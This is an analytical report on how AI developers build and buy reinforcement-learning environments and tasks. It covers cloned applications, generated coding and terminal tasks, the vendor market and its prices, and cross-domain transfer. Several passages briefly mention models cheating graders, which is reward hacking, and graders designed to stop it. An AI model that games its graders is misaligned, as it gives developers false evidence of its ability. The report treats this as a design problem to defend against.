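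andersonbcdefg expects the trade to decline, because AI models can now write such programs and because a copy loses its value once models have learned what it teaches. *CUA-Gym* supports the first point, since agents produced 94 copies with little human help. It doesn't show that those copies are as good as the $300,000 kind. For simple websites, then, neither money nor programmers seem to be a serious limit. Faithful copies of complicated business software are harder to get, partly because the builder has to know in detail how the original behaves.

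### Access to real products, and the legal questions

Software makers already have that knowledge. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI works with the shopping and payments companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think that such partners often help create environments or tasks, though they don't know the details of the agreements. Google has an advantage because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. It has also tightened limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, and Kourabi and Patel point out that this makes the products harder for others to copy.

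Developers may also be buying real workplace data. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired some failed start-ups only for their private code, which can be turned into coding tasks. Real company records contain abandoned plans and contradictory messages that invented records tend to lack, but may also contain personal or confidential information.

Copying a product's interface raises questions of copyright, trademark and trade dress (the distinctive appearance that identifies a product's maker). Garg and colleagues state that their copies are fair use for research, but a company selling copies for profit might find that position harder to defend. *CUA-Gym* describes more precautions for the public versions of its copies, which replace product names with generic ones such as "team-chat-mock", leave out logos, and use neutral colours and newly written text. If a product's terms of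 service forbid even copying its functions, the developers plan to withhold the copy and publish a generic substitute. These steps make the copies look less like the originals, which matters most for agents that work from screenshots.

Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. The dispute concerns the agent's use of the live site, not the copying of the site's design, but it could still affect the value of clones. When site owners block agents, developers have a greater need for copies to train on, but an agent that has learned to shop in a copy of Amazon is of little use if Amazon blocks it from the real site.

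## Generating environments and tasks automatically

AI agents wrote nearly everything in *CUA-Gym*, from the copied applications to the graders. Developers also automate the making of environments for terminal commands, bug fixing, business software and puzzles. A **synthetic environment** is one that a program or AI model wrote mostly without human help. Generating a thousand simple ones can cost less than $1,000 in model time. If training on them improved models as much as training on handmade environments does, supply would hardly limit training.

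### From a random prompt to a training task

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, applied them to work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands:

1. Pick a source of variety. A program randomly chooses a kind of work (such as log analysis), a level of complexity and a scenario (such as an engineer debugging a server).
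2. Write the task. A language model writes an instruction to match, plus a hidden section with the exact file contents, paths and expected results.
3. Build the environment. The model writes a container and tests of its starting state. If the tests fail, the model sees the errors and corrects the container, for up to three rounds.
4. Create the grader. The model writes tests of the finished state. These must fail in the starting state, because otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.
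5. Discard what fails. OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and a program drops every task that o3 never solves.
6. Train a model on the rest.

Step 5 removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. Some of the discarded tasks were impossible, but others were probably only hard. If o3 has a 5% chance of solving a task, it will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The filter also keeps easy tasks, and o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on every attempt. So a model as strong as o3 could have learned from only about a quarter of the candidates. The tasks were more useful for the models Gandhi and colleagues trained, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

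Candidate tasks can be cheap enough that discarding half of them is little loss. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a system that turned 136 existing environments into 105 accepted tasks for $113.66, or $1.08 each. Keeping too many candidates can weaken training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) filtered a generated collection called TMax down to about 30% of its environments. Reinforcement learning on the remainder produced average gains 106% larger on one terminal benchmark, and 30% larger on another, than training on the whole collection. A count of generated tasks can therefore include many that a developer would do better to remove.

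### Large gains on generated tasks, small gains on human-written ones

Gandhi and colleagues tested their models on generated tasks held back from training and on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-curated benchmark of 89 tasks.

| Model | Generated tasks, before → after | TerminalBench 2.0, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
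| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal work | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The second model gained 42.6 percentage points on generated tasks but only 1.2 points on the benchmark, or about one more of its 89 tasks.

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model with better supporting software, solved 42.8% of it. Models trained on another collection that used some human-written requests did no better than these models, so human authorship alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

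But generated tasks differ from real work. Gandhi and colleagues say theirs resemble competitive programming problems more than the vague requests people make. Their best model solved none of the benchmark's tasks in mathematics or machine learning, and they suspect their generator covered those fields too thinly. Generated tasks also tend to be short. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* reports median depths of 5 to 9 turns for existing synthetic collections of terminal tasks. Its own tasks have a median of 45 turns, so a generator can produce longer tasks if designed to.

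### Breaking a working code repository

Making tasks from GitHub bug reports means installing an old version of the project for each report. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead installs the current version of each project once and then plants hundreds of bugs in it. The original code is the reference solution, and the project's own tests are the grader.

They started with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and removed the less popular ones, along with the 12 projects used in SWE-bench. An AI agent installed each project, and a person checked the instructions and confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed. The software then planted bugs in five ways and kept each one that broke at least one working test:

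| How the bug arises | Share that breaks a test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several planted bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A program alters the code by rule, such as deleting a condition | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

About half of the candidates failed, either because no test covered the changed code or because the change didn't break anything. For the rest, a model could write a bug report from the planted change and the output of a failing test.

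Creating the 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. That price includes written reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, and reports for the rest would cost roughly another $1,000. The collection takes up 295 gigabytes because tasks from the same project share an installation. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate installation for each task would take 50 to 150 terabytes.

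The bugs that were easiest to produce were the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues compared different kinds of bug by fine-tuning a small model on the same number of solutions to each. The model solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training on bugs that a model had been asked to add, and 8.6% to 9.2% after training on bugs made by rule-based changes, rewriting functions or undoing pull requests. Undone pull requests gave the best result, though not by a clear margin, and they make up less than 5% of the collection. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to produce more bugs of this kind by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into the kind of faulty code programmers write.

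Planting more bugs also doesn't add projects. All 50,137 tasks come from 128 repositories, with 2,277 from the data-analysis library pandas. Yang and colleagues found that, with the number of training examples fixed at 700, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling improved it by a similar amount. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) instead collects real tasks from 5,200 repositories, which requires installing far more projects.

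### Mining changes that programmers really made

Most changes to a project lack the bug report that DeepSeek's method requires, and many also lack a test. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from any suitable commit and has a model write whatever is missing.

Jain and colleagues' software uses fixed rules and an AI judge to search a project's history for small, self-contained code changes. It runs the project's tests before and after each change to find one that fails before and passes after. If the programmer wrote no such test, a model that can see the real fix writes one. A model then reads the change and the test results and writes a bug report that describes the fault without revealing the solution. Jain and colleagues call this back-translation because it works backwards from the fix to the bug report.

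This produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as relying on human-written bug reports. Removing projects that also appear in SWE-bench, to keep the benchmark a fair test, left 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories. The generated bug reports seem to work about as well for training as human-written ones. Models fine-tuned on 400 example solutions solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified with generated reports and 28.0% with human-written ones.

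The bugs are real, unlike most of those in SWE-smith, but the rules exclude any commit that edits more than 100 lines or five files outside the tests. The tasks therefore underrepresent large changes, which take programmers the most time. Installation also remains partly manual, since old versions of a project need old versions of other software. Jain and colleagues call the process "challenging to scale".

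### Writing applications backed by a database

Code repositories are already available, but companies rarely publish the systems they use for orders or payroll. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent such systems, starting from a list of 100 popular website names.

The model first expands the list into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. A filter removes sites that people only read, because the aim is for agents to practise changing records. For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks, designs a database that can support them and fills it with sample records. It then writes the tools that an agent uses to read and change the database. Writing the tasks first gives the rest of the program a specification to meet. The average application has about 2,000 lines of code, 18.5 database tables and 35 tools.

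The databases, sample data and programs each ran on the first attempt 87–88% of the time, and the model usually fixed the rest after seeing the error. The cost was $57.09 per 100 samples, or about $570 for 1,000 applications with 10,000 tasks.

Code that runs can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two AI models check 100 applications. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, mostly minor faults such as failing to handle an empty field. More seriously, the first model flagged 14.0% of the tasks as impossible because of a bug, and the second flagged 11.5%. If those rates hold for the whole collection, it contains well over a thousand impossible tasks. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model never solved 27.1% of its tasks and the 8-billion-parameter model never solved 23.7%. Bugs probably made some of those tasks impossible.

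Such faults also affect the grader. A program compares the database before and after each attempt, but GPT-5 makes the final decision after reading the comparison and the agent's actions. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 on BFCLv3, a test of tool use. Training raised its score to 60.0 when the program graded alone and to 65.9 when GPT-5 was added.

The improvement was mostly on simple problems. The model gained 26.7 points on BFCLv3 questions that needed few tool calls, but 1.1 points on those that needed the most. The training also penalized badly formatted tool calls, so learning the format may explain part of the gain.

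Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of their applications because they ran short of computing power. For a research group with small models, computing power was scarcer than environments of this quality.

### Combining a fixed set of services

Office work often involves several programs. An employee might look up overdue tickets in a database, check a manual for the correct response and then email the customers. *CompoWorld* (Xiao-Wen Yang, Weiyi Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates such tasks by combining prebuilt services. AI agents wrote 448 services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. A second agent tested each tool against its specification. Where an agent couldn't write a reliable tool, a language model simulates the tool's responses.

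To make a task, a program picks K services, usually five, and draws a random route that visits each of them and returns to at least one. Each step must supply information that the next one needs. An agent then explores the services, writes a scenario to fit the route and carries out the task itself. The grader must accept the agent's solution.

If there are n services, the number of different sets of K is:

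n! / (K!(n − K)!)

With 448 services, there are about 147 billion sets of five and 686 trillion sets of seven. Adding one service creates another 1.66 billion sets of five.

These numbers greatly overstate the supply of new training material. Many sets combine services that have no sensible task in common, and the paper calls the sets only candidates. The sets that make sense overlap heavily. At most 89 sets of five can be chosen without any two sharing a service, because 89 × 5 uses 445 of the 448. Each set has 2,215 others that differ from it by just one service, and an agent learns little if the only change is from one calendar to another. The services fall into about 13 fields, such as sales and data analysis. If services in the same field were interchangeable, there would be only 6,188 different combinations of five. That figure is too low, since two sales programs can work quite differently,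 but it shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as new.

A new combination of services creates new dependencies between them without adding tools or new kinds of stored data, and practice with those dependencies seems to help. In one experiment, one copy of a model trained to imitate 1,000 successful attempts that each used a single service, and another copy trained to imitate 1,000 that each used a combination. The first copy scored 12.83% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and the second scored 33.33%, compared with 10.33% before training. The combined tasks were probably longer, so the second copy may also have seen more actions.

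Going from 1,000 combinations to 3,000 did not further improve the score on AutomationBench and lowered it on one of the three other tests. Nearly all the gains came from imitation; reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 points. So it is still unclear whether billions of combinations would let a developer use much more computing power. *CrossEnv* (2026) gives reinforcement learning a larger role, starting with tasks in two environments, then tasks in three, and then tasks that cross from one field into another.

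### A model that designs its own practice

All of these collections stay the same while the model improves. GenEnv, described earlier, instead trains a second model to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to write entire environments and to act as the agent in them. Each environment is a short Python program with one function that starts the game or task and another that takes the agent's action and returns the result and any reward.

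The model also writes a hint, such as a useful strategy, that must not reveal the answer. It then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's reward depends on the difference:

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one generated task, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is zero if the model has mastered the task or the task is impossible, because the hint makes no difference. Regret can also expose tasks like the coin toss mentioned earlier, since no honest hint makes the outcome easier to guess. However, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward in practice. The other 60% is for tasks with a success rate between 40% and 60%, so the coin toss would still earn more than half of the maximum reward.

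The designer gets new material from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science and from a memory of earlier environments that had high regret. Liu and colleagues removed these parts in turn while training a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Training | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
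| SPADE with an untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the designer's tasks lost almost all their variety, and at one point it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. An untrained designer with no memory wrote varied environments, but training in them left the model worse than it was before any training. Generating more environments is evidently not enough if their difficulty is wrong.

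The fixed pool from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, stopped helping after about 175 steps, and scores then declined. With full SPADE, the model was still doing well late in the 400-step run. This is some of the most direct evidence that a better supply of tasks lets a developer use more computing power. But Liu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same eight tests, and the fixed pool had a different author from SPADE's and no memory. At the end of the full run, only about a third of the environments had a success rate between 20% and 80%, so there was still a lot of waste.

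### How many environments developers report

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 1,827 environments that an AI agent generated for general tasks, each with its own tools. It also reports tens of thousands of coding environments, but it counts each GitHub issue as a separate environment. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses "environment" in a similar way, and its full title refers to scaling real-world environments "to millions". The team used the paper's method to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking, its flagship model at the time. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 items for coding agents, all from real sources.

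Research collections vary as much in how they count environments. *SETA* (2026) has more than 4,500 terminal tasks and counts each one as an environment, while *EnvFactory* (2026) has 2,575 training tasks in 85 environments.

| Source | What counts as one environment | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general work | A generated set of tools and data | 1,827 | Part of 85,267 agent tasks |
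| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, coding | One GitHub issue in its repository | Tens of thousands | 24,667 |
| *SWE-Universe* | One real coding problem with a test script | "Millions", from the title | One each |
| Yang and colleagues (SWE-smith) | One repository | 128 | 50,137 |
| Jain and colleagues (R2E-Gym) | One commit | 8,135 | 8,135 |
| Gandhi and colleagues (Endless Terminals) | One container with one task | 3,255 | 3,255 |
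| *SETA* | One terminal task | More than 4,500 | More than 4,500 |
| Wang and colleagues (Agent World Model) | One application with its database | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| *EnvFactory* | One set of tools with stored data | 85 | 2,575 |
| *CompoWorld* | One combination drawn from 448 services | 3,000 for imitation | 3,000, plus 1,000 for reinforcement learning |

SWE-smith has five times as many tasks as Agent World Model but about an eighth as many environments. The number of tasks is more useful for judging how soon a model will run out of practice, while the number of repositories or applications is a better measure of variety. For example, the 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks used in training come from 10 repositories.

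### Where people and stronger models are still needed

Many of these systems use a strong model to prepare tasks for a weaker one. Agent World Model used GPT-5 to write its applications for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. *CompoWorld* used GLM-5.3 to write its tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to solve them, then trained a smaller Qwen model. *Agent-World* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in a similar role. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to use. If it applied the filter from Endless Terminals with its own model, it would discard every task the model never solves, including the ones the developer most needs.

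Starting from a known answer removes the need for a solver to prove that a task can be solved. In SWE-smith, that answer is the working code that existed before the bug was planted, and in R2E-Gym it is the programmer's fix. Office work usually has no such answer, so the builder has to produce one. SPADE works without a stronger model, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't design environments more complex than it can express in code.

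People still do some of the routine work. Checking installations for SWE-smith took about eight minutes per repository, or about 17 hours for 128 repositories. At that rate, 5,200 repositories would take nearly 700 hours. Developers can avoid some of this work by reusing verified environments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes making new coding tasks from them by rewriting the instructions or adding faults.

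People's knowledge of what the work involves is harder to replace. For semiconductor engineering, *Micius-Flash* (2026) generates environments and tasks from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, AI agents build each coding task, attempt it and inspect it for errors and ways to cheat. But DeepSeek also generates environments from failures that its employees run into while using the model. Gandhi and colleagues suggest having people write more natural requests or check the generated tasks, though this would raise the cost and make the method harder to scale.

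## The market for environments and tasks

A developer that can't generate the tasks it needs can buy them. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were young start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Mechanize, for example, specializes in software engineering tasks. HUD makes tools that wrap an existing program, such as a game or a spreadsheet, so that an agent can operate it. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with code, support tickets, email and chat. It has raised $40 million, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Dina reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026).

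Larger firms such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing used to supply mainly human-labelled data but now also sell environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's yearly revenue at close to $1 billion. Software makers that partner with AI developers probably help build environments too.

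The main buyers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants a crowded market to push prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the buying.

Chinese developers also buy from American firms. The six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with them, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That total covers all kinds of training data, with no separate figure for environments. An article in Lawfare calls for restrictions on such sales on the grounds that good data is the scarcest ingredient in training. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including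 Chinese developers, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### How a developer orders tasks

Some developers have their own environments and ask a vendor only for the contents, such as tool calls, rubrics and grading functions in a set format. Others buy collections the vendor has already made. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the blogger seanzcai adds that researchers often don't know what data they want, so a vendor can help them decide what to build.

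The vendor does a first round of checking. In some Mercor projects, a writer creates each task and a reviewer approves it or sends it back for changes, according to *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese profile of the company (Zhou, 2026).

The buyer then has to judge whether the tasks are useful. In seanzcai's example, tasks that a model never solves in one try are still worth having if it solves 30% of them within 30 tries, but not if it solves none within 200. For a single task, a 30% chance of success within 30 tries means a pass rate of about 1.2% per try, a little below the usual threshold of 2–3%.

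A developer can test whether a vendor's tasks improve a model by training one copy with the vendor's data and another without it. Chinese developers now test vendors this way and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade. The article describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the rest were padding, so a buyer who checked only the beginning would have been satisfied.

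Benchmark scores are a weaker test because some vendors sell both the benchmark and the training data. seanzcai complains that large vendors write unrealistic benchmarks and then supply data that raises scores on them.

Buyers can also pay to keep tasks from their rivals. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A start-up would need four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much, and most have no more than three, so exclusivity is usually the better deal for the seller. But several developers may then pay for nearly identical environments, using up skilled labour that could have gone into new ones.

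Customers reorder mainly to replace tasks that a model has mastered, but orders can stop suddenly. In November 2025, a Mercor project involving Meta's short videos ended abruptly. Its chat group had once had more than 5,000 members. Contractors told Forbes that some people earning $21 an hour were then offered another project at $16. Mercor disputed the reporting, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, later said the company had told recruits the work was temporary.

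### What a task costs

In early 2026, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A few especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at a newer developer had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 150 to 2,500 tasks at the usual prices.

Much of the money pays for expert labour. Zhou describes a Mercor advertisement offering $70 to $80 an hour to lawyers with experience in China. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If the same split applied to each task, a $2,000 task would cover about 18 hours of such a lawyer's time, and a $200 task would cover less than two hours. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro needed about that long just to check a finished task. A $200 task therefore can't include much checking by well-paid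 experts. If training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, as Mechanize estimates, saving money on checking may waste more than it saves.

It is unclear whether prices rose or fell during 2026. In November, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reported Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a complex piece of office work. These are within the American range, but the records may come without a grader, so they aren't the same product.

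Prices for whole environments are also unclear. In May, the blogger tomwong001 wrote in *The data industry is still immature* that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly paid over $1 million for a single environment. That is more than three times the $300,000 quoted to Barber and Denain for a good copy of Slack, but the post doesn't define an environment, so the higher price may be for a larger product.

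Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (Qiezi, 2026). This indirectly suggests that competition is not quickly driving prices down, though the margin could also have risen because Mercor paid contractors less or sold more of its profitable services.

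### Mercor's growth

Mercor began in 2023 by finding Indian engineers for American start-ups. It later recruited more than a thousand engineers for Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data, and then started selling directly to AI developers.

The technology publication The Information reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the 2026 revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

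Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. If they receive two thirds of it, that would be about $410 million for the half-year. In May, Mercor said it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week and that more than 30,000 were active each week. That averages about $470 a week per person, or roughly six hours' work at the lawyers' rate, so many contractors must work part-time or for much lower pay. Mercor also sells evaluations and other expert work, so the revenue figures don't show how much it earns from environments.

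In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of workplace applications. Mercor was already a customer. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune a few months earlier, largely with a purchase in mind, as Riley reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Mercor's experts can now write tasks for Deeptune's software, so Mercor can sell the tasks and software together.

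In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom among the investors. Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, and Mercor has not disclosed how much was new capital (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October.

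Mercor's dependence on a few customers is risky. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by late July, Qiezi reports. Mercor has told investors that it expects nearly $69 billion of revenue in 2030, with less than a third from model developers and most of the rest from large companies in other industries. Even so, the forecast could require model developers to pay Mercor as much as $23 billion that year, about 20 times the rate they were paying in early 2026.

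### Why developers also build their own

The investor Jennifer Li said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* in September 2025 that "all the big AI labs are building RL environments in-house." Building in-house avoids paying a vendor's profit margin and keeps a developer's training priorities secret. It also makes sense in fields such as AI research, where the developer's own staff are experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved much more of the work in-house. OpenAI, for example, is building its own team of human experts to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

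In China, researchers spend considerable time making environments themselves, partly because vendors' data is relatively poor, according to an account of Chinese developers quoted by bayesiansapien (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba have internal labelling teams to help.

A company with a suitable product can use it as the training environment. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect said in *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that Cursor trained its Composer 1 model inside its own code editor. The model practised with the same tools it would later use for customers, so Cursor didn't need a clone of the editor.

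Developers can also divide the work with a vendor. Mercor, for example, offers to recruit and manage experts while the customer keeps control of the data and can deal with the experts directly. Vendors' sales figures exclude what developers build themselves, so a developer that spends little on vendors may still have many tasks.

### Free environments

Prime Intellect's Environments Hub lets people share environments publicly, and the company pays bounties for ones it wants. Prime Intellect sells computing power and training software, and a large free collection of environments gives customers more reason to use those products. Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, launched a similar project called OpenEnv in October 2025.

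In the podcast, Prime Intellect's Will Brown says a company can use the same environment to test models, train them by reinforcement learning, or collect a large model's successful attempts for a smaller model to imitate.

The blogger andersonbcdefg argues that free collections of environments will force companies to make paid ones much better. But a developer's rivals can use free environments too, so these don't provide the advantage that exclusive contracts do. Some environments on Prime Intellect's bounty list are also based on well-known benchmarks, and a developer that trains on a benchmark can no longer use it as a fair test.

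### What developers spend

The most widely quoted figure comes from The Information, where Palazzolo reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year (*How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*). According to the news site ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments together in 2025, and $8 billion in 2030.

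Anthropic's spending may have been much lower. In January 2026, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that its spending on environments would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring the total to only $450 million. Wing VC led an investment round in Bespoke Labs and benefits if the market looks large, so a low estimate from it is more believable than a high one. tomwong001 similarly reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neither company publishes the figure.

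Foody thinks some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, that would cost between $120 million and $1.2 billion a year, so spending $1 billion seems possible. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

Huxiu's estimate for China is smaller, with a core budget for advanced training data of 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is less than the $500 million that Chinese developers reportedly spend with American firms alone, so the two estimates probably count different things.

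### Whether the business can last

Scale AI shows how quickly customers can leave. It had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta took a large stake, several other developers mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they were requesting.

A column in The Information, *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, argues that these businesses have no lasting protection from competition. A few contracts can bring a start-up to $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly, but a new rival can do the same. andersonbcdefg expects computer science graduates to enter the field in large numbers, and compares its sellers to the low-paid workers who labelled data for earlier chatbots and lost that work once models could do it. In this view, firms that supply experts, such as Mercor and Surge, will last longer than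 firms that copy websites, but only until the experts' knowledge is no longer useful for training models.

Sellers and their investors agree that environments become obsolete, but see this as a source of repeat business. Wing VC argues that as models improve, they master old tasks and find new ways to cheat, which makes grading harder. It expects developers to keep needing new environments from firms with strong research teams. This is a good reason to expect continued demand, but developers also have research teams and could make the replacements themselves.

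Sellers also hope to find customers outside AI development. Foody argues that every job will need its own agents, which companies will have to test and train on their own procedures. But only about 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers other than model developers.

Sellers benefit when developers and investors believe that environments are scarce. When Foody announced the Deeptune purchase, he wrote that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves." seanzcai, who offers to help companies improve their data, likewise writes that buyers are willing to pay for more than is being produced. Both may be right, but Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled in ten months, which suggests that developers can buy much more work from experts within months. Revenue doesn't measure how useful that work is, though, and Chinese developers' decisions to drop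 vendors suggest that good tasks are much scarcer than sellers.

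## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other skills

Mathematics and code provide most of the tasks that a program can grade easily. If practising them also made a model better at law, accounting and project planning, developers would need few tasks in those fields, and the difficulty of building such tasks would hardly limit training. If the model improves mainly on similar tasks, each kind of work needs its own environments and graders. Researchers use the term **transfer** for improvement on work that training did not include.

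Training on mathematics problems could help a model answer legal questions in several ways. The model might learn reasoning habits, such as checking a result or backtracking from an approach that fails. It might gain knowledge, although rewarding right answers teaches it few facts that it didn't already have. It might also become familiar with tools or answer formats. A model that learns to put its answer where the grader checks will score higher on many tests without reasoning any better. Test scores don't separate these effects, which is one reason published experiments seem to disagree.

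### Six domains, trained one at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compiled Guru, a collection of about 92,000 tasks in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out a program's output or input without running it) and questions about tables. For both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they trained a separate copy on 3,000 tasks from each domain, then gave every copy the same 13 tests.

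Qwen improved readily at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on other domains. It improved much less at logic, simulation and table questions unless its training included the domain being tested. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's pretraining, which included so much mathematics, code and science that training on almost anything could bring out abilities it already had. Even in mathematics and code, the gains from other domains were mostly on easier tests, and were much smaller on the AIME competition and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. These two harder tests are closer to what the developer of a strong model needs.

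The 7-billion-parameter Guru model, trained on the whole collection, scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. Open-Reasoner-Zero, built on the same version of Qwen but trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0%. Even when all models had many tries at each puzzle, the Guru models solved more puzzles than the original Qwen models did, which suggests that they learned something new in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports this possibility. In its small artificial setting, a model trained with accurate and detailed rewards learned behaviour it had almost never produced before. Programs can generate zebra puzzles, so tasks may be cheap to produce even in a field where training on other subjects doesn't help.

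Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. (A "base" model has gone through pretraining but has not yet learned to follow instructions.) Each copy trained on 5,000 tasks from one domain:

| Training tasks | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.7% → 19.6% | 21.3% → 30.3% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
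| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.6% → 36.9% | 22.3% → 25.9% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.1% → 21.5% | 21.1% → 97.7% | 2.8% → 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.7% → 29.2% | 20.1% → 32.9% | 2.3% → 29.0% |

The pattern matches Guru's. Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, but improving at logic or puzzles required training on tasks of that kind.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning

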